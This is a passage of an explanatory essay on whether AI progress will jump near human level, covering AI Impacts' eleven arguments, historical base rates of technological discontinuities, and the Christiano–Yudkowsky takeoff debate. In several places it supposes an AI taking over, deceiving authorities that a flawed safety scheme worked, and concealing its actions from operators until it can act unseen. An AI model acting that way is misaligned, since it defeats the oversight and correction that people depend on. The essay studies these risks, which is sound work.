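# Arguments that AI progress will jump near human level, and how well they hold up

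## What counts as a jump in AI progress

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can. Researchers disagree about how AI will reach that level and what will happen afterwards. Gradualists expect a series of systems, each a little better than the last, with no sudden change in AI's effect on the world. Others expect a jump, or discontinuity, meaning an advance that puts AI far above its past trend.

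Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts collected eleven arguments for a jump on a web page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (23 February 2018, last updated May 2020). For each argument, the page gives counterarguments and a "status", which contains the group's verdict and usually lists findings that would change it. The group found none of the arguments convincing, but it called the matter an open question because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

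Grace (2018) wrote *Will AI see sudden progress?* out of concern that advanced AI might let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She thought this could happen without a jump, but that it was less likely. A jump could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. It could also make the future depend on the release of a single system. AI Impacts reasoned that whether to plan for either possibility depends largely on how likely a jump is. Grace was also disappointed that the debate had changed few minds and that much of the evidence was shared only in private conversations. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, had the same idea at the same time and published his own assessment.

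The dispute was already ten years old by then. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued about it at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, which he called "foom". Hanson expected many small improvements, spread across competing organisations, so that no project would get far ahead of the others. Christiano later took up much of Hanson's side. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that gradual progress would let people test systems slightly below human level and leave ordinary political and economic competition to shape the outcome, while sudden progress would give little warning.

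### The eleven arguments

AI Impacts gave each argument a short name:

- Hominid variation: humans achieved vastly more than other apes after a short stretch of evolution, so AI might make a similar leap.
- Brain scaling: if small differences in brain size produce large differences in ability, extra computing power might do the same for AI.
- Intelligence explosion: AI that does AI research would speed up its own improvement, and each step would make the next one faster.
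- One algorithm: intelligence might rest on one simple method, which researchers could find in a single step.
- Deployment scaling: once one human-level system exists, its makers can quickly copy it onto many machines.
- Train versus test: finding and training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever manages the first two could run a vast number of copies.
- Starting high: a new kind of technology might score far above zero on an important measure in its first working version.
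- AlphaZero: the game-playing program of that name may have been a jump, in which case similar technology might produce more.
- Uneven skills: a system good enough to replace a person at every part of a job would already be far better than people at some parts.
- Payoff thresholds: a small technical gain can bring a large gain in value or power, as when boats become just good enough to reach the next island.
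- Human-competition threshold: in a world that humans dominate, going from slightly worse than people to slightly better might bring a large gain.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. It measures the jump's size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. In computer chess, for example, the ratings of the best programs climbed fairly steadily for years, then jumped in 2007 by as much as they had previously risen in a little over five years.

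Suppose the best translation program scores 50 on some test, and the best score has been rising by 2 points a year. If a new program then scores 70, the jump is worth ten years, because a 20-point gain would have taken ten years at the previous rate. If it had scored 54, the jump would be worth two years and few people would remark on it. By AI Impacts' count, jumps of more than ten years are rare in the history of technology.

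The result depends on how one extends the trend, which AI Impacts leaves to judgment. For example, a measure might stand at 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years and then jump to 64. That jump equals three years of progress if one assumes the measure would have kept doubling every year, but fourteen if one assumes it would have kept growing by 4 a year, its most recent gain.

Whether something counts as a jump depends even more on what is measured. The number of Xootr-brand scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because the number had never risen before, that one scooter represents infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts treats such first appearances separately, under "starting high". Among measures with a history, narrow ones still jump more easily. The group expects the distance a Xootr scooter can cover per dollar to be jumpier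 than the distance any scooter can cover per dollar, which it expects to be jumpier than the distance per dollar for transport as a whole. That last metric is broader because it also includes older technologies, such as bicycles and trains. Measures that nobody is trying to improve can jump just because someone takes an interest. AI Impacts' example is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which one rich enthusiast could suddenly increase.

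The choice of measure matters in serious cases too, such as whether nuclear weapons were a discontinuity. Explosive power per unit of mass jumped when they arrived, but AI Impacts notes that explosive power per dollar did not obviously jump, because the first bombs were so expensive. AI progress can be measured in even more ways, including exam scores, the share of paid work that machines can do, company revenue and the ability to overpower a government. A jump in one of these need not come with a jump in the others.

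### Capability, impact, speed and date

People who argue about jumps in AI progress often mean different things. A jump can be in capability, meaning a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, or in impact, meaning a sudden rise in how much they change the world, and either can happen without the other.

Yudkowsky gave several examples in a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile had almost been able to sustain one. The physical change was continuous, but the earlier pile was of little use as a source of power. Capability can also jump without much change in impact. If a program designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients gain almost nothing, because design was not what delayed vaccines. Yudkowsky expected bureaucracy to limit the impact of such advances until an AI was capable enough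 to get around it.

The speed of AI progress is also a separate question from whether it jumps. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and for years people argued over whether it would be fast or slow. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a later shift towards asking whether it would be continuous or discontinuous. In that usage, takeoff can be short and still continuous, provided that AI improves without sudden leaps. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The comparison illustrates a forecast of fast but continuous progress by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about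 three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

The date when human-level AI arrives is separate from all of these, since a smooth trend could reach human level next year and a sudden jump could reach it in 2080. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that debates about AI risk a decade ago often centred on the date. By 2026, even people with little fear of AI often expected human-level systems within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that many of them stay calm because they expect the effects on the physical world to take much longer.

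Cotra proposes measuring this by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. AI Impacts uses the same unit, but Cotra uses it to measure a rate. Ten years of progress every year for five years would be an enormous acceleration, and it could happen without any single advance standing out from those around it.

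### Jumps to human level and jumps beyond it

A jump could also be either to human-level AI or from it. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel 2020) calls the first *sudden emergence*, in which AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until an extremely capable one abruptly appears. It calls the second *explosive aftermath*, in which AI improves extremely quickly to superintelligence, a level far above any human, once the first highly capable system exists. "Hard takeoff" can mean either, and Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* notes that listeners often cannot tell which one a speaker intends.

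Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why the distinction matters in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought the classic writings on AI risk argued at length for the explosive aftermath but often took the sudden emergence for granted. They started from what he called, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase, a "brain in a box" scenario, in which the world has only narrow AI systems of modest importance and then, over a day or perhaps a month, gets one that matches a person in most abilities. The usual arguments about self-improvement start from the point where that system exists.

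Garfinkel sketched another path, in which AI systems each year learn to do more of the tasks that people do. Individual systems also gradually become more general and independent, and they pursue goals over longer periods. Eventually one system can do everything a person can. By then, it may have been far better than people at most tasks for years, and many other very capable systems already exist. If so, there may never be a moment when a single system matches people and all others lag behind.

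A person can accept one kind of jump and reject the other, and the eleven arguments divide roughly along this line. The argument from a single missing algorithm is mainly about a jump to human level, while the intelligence explosion is mainly about what happens after that. However, AI Impacts points out that AI might begin to speed up AI research well before anyone recognises it as human-level in general.

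### Christiano's test

Christiano wanted a definition that both sides could check, so his 2018 essay defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. Christiano predicted a slow takeoff because he thought that AI strong enough to drive, say, 50% growth would come before AI strong enough to drive 100%, and that years would probably separate the two. He also treated output as a rough gauge of other effects, including military ones.

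However, the test does not isolate jumps, as arithmetic from the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* helps to show. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, and that human output is 1 and AI output is *a*, so world output is 1 + *a*. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when 1 + 3*a* = 2(1 + *a*), or *a* = 1, when AI produces as much as all humans together. Four years earlier AI produced 1/81 as much, so world output has grown from about 1.01 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling, so Christiano's condition holds.

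If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins at *a* = 1/8, and in the four years before it AI has added only about an eighth to world output. The condition fails, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI output has followed a smooth curve. On these assumptions, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is near a tripling of AI output every year. Christiano's test therefore measures how steep the curve is more than whether it has a break.

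Yudkowsky agreed that the test separated his view from Christiano's, but he did not accept that output was a good thing to watch. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that world output tends to keep to its trend, and that regulation and caution would stop weaker AI systems from changing it. An AI able to build its own advanced technology could break the trend without anyone restoring it. If he is right, years of ordinary growth are no reason to feel reassured. They are also only weak evidence against Christiano, since his forecast also allows ordinary growth until AI becomes very powerful.

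Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected on different grounds. He argued that people should care about the *point of no return*, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come years before economic growth speeds up. Raising world output requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, whereas an AI might gain political or military control with fewer skills and in less time. It might only need to persuade the authorities that a faulty safety scheme had worked. Governments could also keep their best systems to themselves, so that those systems never affected the economy.

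Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not speed up much until around 1850. A critic replied that growth in the conquering countries had sped up much earlier. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, and both rates were high by the standards of earlier millennia. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. It is still a reason to be wary of world totals, which can hide a change that is obvious in one region.

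He would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that make it safer: small failures that serve as warnings, a variety of AI systems, widespread awareness of the risk, capable AI in many hands, and a world already visibly in upheaval. These conditions are closer to what people worry about, but much harder to measure. The definition also affects the forecasts. Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 70% in the everyday sense and about 85% by the output test, while Christiano put it at about 30% by the output test.

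### Gradual progress can still be dangerous

Christiano's 2018 essay is among the best-known statements of gradualism, but he has never offered it as a reason for calm. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and are in charge on Earth, while a citizen or a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes that definition and his estimate that the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

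A week later Christiano gave figures for a shorter period, saying that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looks more like 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. In that interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. These figures are one researcher's judgments, not the output of a formal model. One of his reasons was that AI systems had produced a great many mathematical results in about a month.

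A smooth trend can also be hard to act on. Garfinkel argued that gradual progress helps because people see problems coming and meet small failures before large ones. But he named climate change as a problem people have seen coming and still not dealt with adequately. If AI goes from useful to overwhelming in a year or two, the small failures may come too close together for anyone to learn much from them.

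Christiano's new estimates are in tension with his old test. At 3% a year, world output grows by about 13% in four years, far short of doubling. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within the following year, it would not have doubled over any four-year period beforehand. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if each AI system had been only slightly better than the last.

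## The case for expecting gradual progress

Gradualists treat smooth progress as the default and want a reason to think that AI will be an exception. They defend this default with the base rate of large discontinuities across technologies, and with Christiano's argument that a slightly cruder version of any powerful AI would come first and have almost as much impact.

### How often technologies jump

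In 2018 AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps in technological progress "extremely low". The group had verified about five jumps worth more than ten years of progress and knew of several other likely ones. Its documented cases were nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. It did not count a measure's first rise above zero. Its search was unfinished, and it published a much larger investigation in 2020.

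AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies where progress might have jumped, many of them in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers then looked for measures of progress in the cases they chose, preferring those with historical data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) explains the calculation. For each trend, the researchers decided whether past progress looked linear or exponential, extended it from the latest data point, and compared the result with the next data point. They then took the time the gain would have needed at the old rate and subtracted the time it took, so a hundred years of progress made in five years counts as a jump of 95 years.

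The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. When data points are few or erratic, one can fall far from a fitted line without anything remarkable having happened.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that each caused a large, robust jump in at least one trend. (She gave the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another, but the percentages use 38.)

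| Advance | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
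| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

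Five other events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from the researchers' extrapolations by at least ten years, but Grace did not find this remarkable because the trends were so unclear.

These are not the ten most important inventions in history. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The researchers found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, and no robust jump from the printing press. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, also contained no jump of more than ten years' progress. AlexNet, a neural network that made a famous advance in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which covered only two years.

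The *Great Eastern* shows how much the size of a jump depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The ship was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expected ships to grow linearly or exponentially. But British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a fixed date. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Christiano expects AI to bring accelerating growth of this kind, so he would count fewer advances in AI as jumps than someone who extends a straight line.

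### From past jumps to a base rate

Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. How rare they seem depends on what one counts:

- About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps.
- About 14% of the total progress in a trend came from such jumps.
- 32% of trends (12 of 38) contained at least one.

The lowest and highest figures are consistent because a trend contains many advances. If every new record had a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, a trend with 27 records would have a 32% chance of containing at least one. The 14% is higher than the 1.4% because a jump adds more progress than an ordinary advance. In a trend made up of 99 advances of 1 point each and one jump of 16 points, only 1% of the advances are jumps, but the jump accounts for 14% of the progress (16 of 115 points).

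The 14% figure is the most relevant to AI, because the question is whether AI will leap past a particular level of ability, human level, or move through it in small steps. The 32% figure counts a jump at any point in the period for which the researchers had data, often centuries. Large jumps look rarer still when measured per year, averaging about one per trend every thousand years.

All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers studied cases that people had suggested as likely jumps. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound. Some errors lower the figures, since the researchers often studied only part of a trend's history and may have missed jumps where data were poor.

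The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, including candles, condoms and perpetual-motion machines, read up on each one and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He classed 12 of the definite or possible jumps as big (24% of the 50 technologies), including those in aviation, radar, printing and aluminium production.

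Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but his judgments are looser. He did not require numerical data, and he admitted that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. Critics disputed several cases. He listed the MOSFET, the transistor that made integrated circuits possible, as a possible big jump, but at first it was slower and less reliable than the older type, and computing kept getting cheaper at much the same rate when it appeared in 1959. He also listed the rise of petroleum from about 1850 as a big jump, but one critic thought the ability to heat a home was a better measure than the amount of oil people used.

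AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three of them. Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test, which would make 4 in 50, or 8%. That is a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%. Cutting the 14% figure to a quarter as well gives a 3 or 4% chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large, robust jump. The calculation is rough, partly because a technology is broader than a trend, but the result is close to the 5% that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used as a starting point in a 2021 discussion.

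The base rate for jumps of a century or more is therefore fairly described as "low", but "extremely low" fits only the chance that any single advance, or any single year, will bring one. The phrase is even less accurate for the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used in 2018, since 42% of its trends contained a robust jump of at least that size. AI Impacts still used "extremely low" in a version of its page dated May 2020, a month after it published the investigation, and that version still described the investigation as unfinished.

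### Which measures jump

The investigation supports gradualists more strongly in another respect. Most of the jumps were in what the researchers called *product features*, such as a ship's size, which are desirable but not the product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, robust or not, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends were closer to a product's main purpose, such as how well a treatment for syphilis works, and they had two jumps in total, neither large.

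Only three trends measured overall value, taking cost into account, and none of them jumped. Even explosive power per dollar did not jump when nuclear weapons arrived. But Grace warned that these trends were hard to measure and that the researchers could have missed something.

AI companies want their systems to be useful, so usefulness should improve more smoothly than most other measures of AI progress. An ability that nobody was trying to improve could still jump, and that ability might be dangerous.

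Jumps also tended to coincide with a lasting change of pace. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump, although Grace checked this only quickly. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 superconductor was discovered and by 5.7 kelvin a year after. If AI progress did jump, there would be little reason to expect it to return to its old pace.

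### Christiano's cruder version

Christiano argues for gradual progress without relying on a count of past jumps. A cruder version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so someone will usually build it earlier. A slightly cruder version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as much impact, so before an AI transforms the world, there should be one that nearly does. The same reasoning applies to that AI and to each one before it, back to systems people already use. The argument fails only if a small loss of quality somewhere in this sequence removes most of the impact.

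Christiano thought the argument had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Competition helps to explain why. If a small improvement would bring a large reward, someone has probably already made it, and the more people and money a field attracts, the fewer such improvements remain. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he attributed the sudden progress of computer Go to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records. He expected total investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, which would leave few chances for a new entrant to cause a similar jump. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world spent $1 trillion on AI research in a single year after spending $100 billion in all the years before.

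Yudkowsky accepted that cruder versions usually come first, but he thought this was often irrelevant. People can nearly always find a precursor in hindsight, but it may have done nothing useful or, as with the first nuclear reactor, have existed only an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but none was a working aeroplane that flew 80% slower.

His main objection was to the claim about impact. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions, and no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth 10% as much as Amazon. Similarly, an AI built on 19 of the 20 crucial insights might be much less than 95% as intelligent as one built on all 20. Circumstances can also turn a small difference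 in ability into a large difference in behaviour. For example, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

These examples show that the closest forerunner of an important technology can be nearly worthless. They are weaker evidence that large impacts arrive suddenly, because the new technology itself often has little impact at first. As Astral Codex Ten notes, cryptocurrency was still small and hard to use in 2010, and it took most of the following decade to become a big business. The technology with a tenth of Bitcoin's later impact was Bitcoin itself a few years earlier. The Wright Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the first nonstop Atlantic crossing came 16 years later. The atomic bomb supports Yudkowsky's argument better than the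 reactor does, because the first bombs could already destroy a city.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the Wright Flyer to sum up the disagreement. As he describes it, Yudkowsky thinks AI's equivalent of the Flyer is still to come and could simply start working one day. Christiano thinks that equivalent was AlexNet, and that AI is now going through the same kind of slow development that led from the first flights to commercially useful aircraft.

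Christiano's claim was about what earlier systems could do. He also told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view about whether precursors would have 90% of the technology. If an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he thought an AI that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and already taken off. Counting shared ideas therefore does not test his claim. A counterexample would be a case where the best way of doing something valuable improved enormously overnight, even though many people were already spending heavily on it.

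The first transatlantic telegraph cable comes fairly close to being a sudden jump. Ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London, and the cable could do it in hours. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month.

Yudkowsky's view that regulation would hold back weaker AI also counts against the claim about impact. He pointed out that slightly improving e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have been no use because it was already illegal, and that only something as different as Bitcoin could get round the rules. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. This part of the dispute is as much about politics as technology, so Christiano could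 be wrong about it even if AI's abilities grow smoothly.

### Smooth scores and sudden abilities

A smooth measure can also hide sudden changes in what a system can do. *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower scores are better. Astral Codex Ten reports an exchange in which Matthew Barnett observed that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3, released in 2020, had gained abilities that nobody had predicted, and that a particular score doesn't show when a model will stop being a toy and become useful. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to danger in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that nobody knows where on such a graph an AI becomes able to kill everyone.

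Christiano answered that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about revenue, the jobs AI does or any benchmark already in use, and that Yudkowsky should propose another measure if he disliked these. This is a good reply for AI's economic effects, which people can track year by year. It is less reassuring for an ability such as designing a superweapon, because the useful scores would come from systems that could already almost design one.

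### The burden of proof

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's essay assumed smooth progress, listed ways each argument for a jump might fail, and then returned to its original assumption. He said an essay could just as easily assume a fast takeoff and show that each argument for a slow one might be wrong. He also objected that the essay gave no specific examples of smooth progress that readers could compare with AI.

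AI Impacts published such cases in 2020, the year before Yudkowsky's complaint, and they make the two essays less symmetrical. An author who expected jumps by default would have to explain why such a small share of past advances were jumps. Astral Codex Ten compares the situation to crossing a gently sloping plateau for a thousand miles. A traveller who predicts a huge cliff just out of sight needs more evidence than one who expects the slope to continue, even if there have been three smaller cliffs along the way.

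However, the record is evidence about AI only if AI belongs with the technologies in it. Yudkowsky raised this concern in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, his first response to Grace's 2018 work. He found it hard to tell where Grace was using average progress as evidence about how effort turns into results, and where she was simply putting AI in a class of gradual things and demanding "big proof burdens" of anyone who disagreed. For example, researchers can check whether competition between AI companies uses up the easy improvements, but it is harder to settle whether AI should count as one more technology or as a new kind of mind, like that of humans, who took over the planet.

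Rob Bensinger, another colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the same point in 2021 by imagining an alien who predicted in 1800 that new physics would one day allow bombs powerful enough to level a city. The history of ships and buildings would be almost no help in working out whether such a bomb might destroy the whole Earth, because that would depend on the physics.

Shah replied that the history of technology still provides a starting point, to revise as we learn more. For example, if you know only that Alice has a home in the United States, you should doubt that she keeps a fake skeleton hidden in it, but you should doubt it much less once you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. New physics similarly gave people a specific reason to expect a jump with the atomic bomb. Shah saw no comparable reason in AI, since he did not see why the human brain was a different kind of thing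 from existing neural networks.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also did not see how he could give Yudkowsky's kind of jump more than a 5% chance without giving the same chance to every startup with a plausible plan to revolutionise its industry.

Shah's approach sensibly gives the base rate the most weight when people know little about how a technology works, and less as they learn more. Bensinger's example shows that details of how a technology works can completely change the answer, but it does not show that this is true of AI.

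Soares thought the word "discontinuity" misdescribed his view. He mainly expected new systems to start on much steeper curves than old ones, as Google's search engine did when it went from not working to working a little. He thought some of these systems might pass all human knowledge in an afternoon. Grace replied that she too was usually thinking of one system doing much better than the previous one.

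Grace's data contain clear examples of what Soares described. Aeroplane speeds were rising faster than ship speeds, but aeroplanes could not compete on the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as ships. In 1957 missiles overtook aeroplanes in a similar way, cutting the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. Grace noted that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted this. If AI follows the same pattern, people should be able to see the new kind of system improving before it overtakes the others, unless it does so within days.

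Christiano considered whether the eleven arguments for a jump might be strong together even if each is weak. He rejected this because he thought each one was perfectly consistent with continuous, accelerating growth. A fact is evidence for a jump only if it is more likely when AI will jump than when it won't, so eleven facts that are equally likely either way leave the odds unchanged.

Small differences add up, though. Suppose the chance of a jump starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and eleven independent arguments each multiply those odds by 1.2. Together they multiply the odds by about 7.4, which raises the chance to 28%.

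The eleven arguments overlap, however. AI Impacts judges hominid variation and brain scaling together because they are so closely related, and it treats train versus test as a variant of deployment scaling. Their combined weight therefore depends mainly on how strong the few distinct arguments are. Christiano thought the best of these was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

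## What the gap between humans and chimpanzees shows

Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, and their brains look much alike. Yet humans have built nuclear power plants and flown to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing of the kind. The argument that AI Impacts calls *hominid variation* treats this contrast as a precedent for AI:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close in biology and in evolutionary time.
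2. Humans have achieved enormously more than chimpanzees.
3. A small change to a mind near human level can therefore bring an enormous gain.
4. AI researchers may make a similar change, so AI may make a similar leap.

Both sides accept the first two statements. They disagree about what caused the gap and whether the same cause could operate in AI research.

If the argument works, it undermines Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual progress, which is that a slightly cruder version of a powerful AI would have almost as much impact. Yudkowsky gave chimpanzees as one example of a precursor with 95% of the technology but less than 10% of the impact.

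### What natural selection favoured

AI Impacts objected that natural selection appears to have favoured the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, not the things humans now excel at. The group thought it quite unclear whether humans surpass earlier hominids in that ability by more than earlier hominids surpass other animals. If selection didn't favour what humans now excel at, a designer who aimed at human-like success from the start could probably have got something humanlike, though somewhat worse, out of a chimpanzee-sized brain.

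Christiano (2018) developed the same objection in *Takeoff speeds*. Natural selection cannot look ahead, so it does not favor chimpanzees with a slight gift for science merely because their distant descendants might build rockets. It also acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation, even though groups benefit greatly. Christiano therefore would not be surprised if simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture.

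AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems. Christiano argued in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that they will optimise the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee for usefulness, and that the result will look nothing like a real chimpanzee. He thought such a system would almost certainly have been enough to give someone a decisive strategic advantage in 2018.

Christiano also argued that his explanation limits how strongly the human case supports a jump. Suppose the explanation had a 50% chance of being true before anyone looked at apes, and that, if true, it would make a gap like the real one certain. The gap would then have had at least a 50% chance of appearing even if intelligence were no more prone to jumps than other technologies. Its chance of appearing can't exceed 100% under any theory, so the gap can at most double the odds of a jump. A 5% chance of a jump would therefore rise to just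 under 10% at most.

But if Christiano's explanation had only a 5% chance of being true, the odds of a jump could rise twentyfold, taking its probability from 5% to 51%. Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away the few cases that don't fit often deserve a low probability. The strength of Christiano's limit therefore depends on how natural his explanation seems.

### Small changes that generalise widely

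In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky first responded that he did not see how this answered the argument. Hominids became good at science and engineering very quickly, and the fact that natural selection was not favouring those abilities doesn't explain the speed. If anything, an ability that appears quickly as a by-product must be easy to acquire. Yudkowsky could imagine a detailed argument that would supply the missing explanation, but he was not sure it was the one Grace intended.

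In his essay, Christiano accepts that the change that set humans apart from chimpanzees may have been simple. For that reason, he expects AI developers to make a similar change early, while their systems are still crude in other ways. If engineers spent decades improving engines for pumping water and then fitted one with wheels, its speed on the road would jump from zero to an impressive level. A carmaker fits the wheels at the start, so the car's speed rises with the quality of the engine.

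Yudkowsky made a fuller case in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which our ancestors practised. Natural selection favoured brains that could chip flint handaxes, make water pouches and outwit other humans, and those same brains could also learn these sciences. Selection adds only a few genes at a time, so Yudkowsky concluded that some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must add many abilities at once. In his words, there are places in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability".

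Yudkowsky therefore thinks that what natural selection favoured does not matter much, because the small change exists whichever process finds it. He does not think the differences between evolution and AI research show that AI will progress smoothly.

Yudkowsky conceded that generality should develop along a somewhat different curve if people aim for it, and he found it very plausible that AI will first become general in a system less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he denied that this makes the outcome gradual, because the developers could then give the system 100 times as much computing power, and it might already have skills that no early human had, such as writing code. Christiano's view requires an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, and nothing much more general during those four years. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such an interval.

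The human case shows that a small change can have very wide effects, but it is weaker evidence that AI developers will find nothing valuable before they find such a change. Yudkowsky himself described GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing program, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", broader in some ways than an animal's but less deep. He allowed that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeated small corrections, leads somewhat more in the direction Christiano expected. GPT-3's successors have since become useful in many kinds of work, which no chimpanzee could do, while remaining worse than people at some of it. AI systems below human level have therefore so far resembled Christiano's description more than they have resembled chimpanzees. A deeper kind of generality could still come, depending on whether researchers are missing a key algorithm.

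### Whether developers could make the same mistake

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that Christiano makes two claims in his reply. The first is that the rise of humans would have been much less abrupt if natural selection had favoured culture all along. The second is that AI developers will always optimise for whatever makes AI more capable. Ngo focused on culture because nearly all intellectual work consists of absorbing and building on what other people know.

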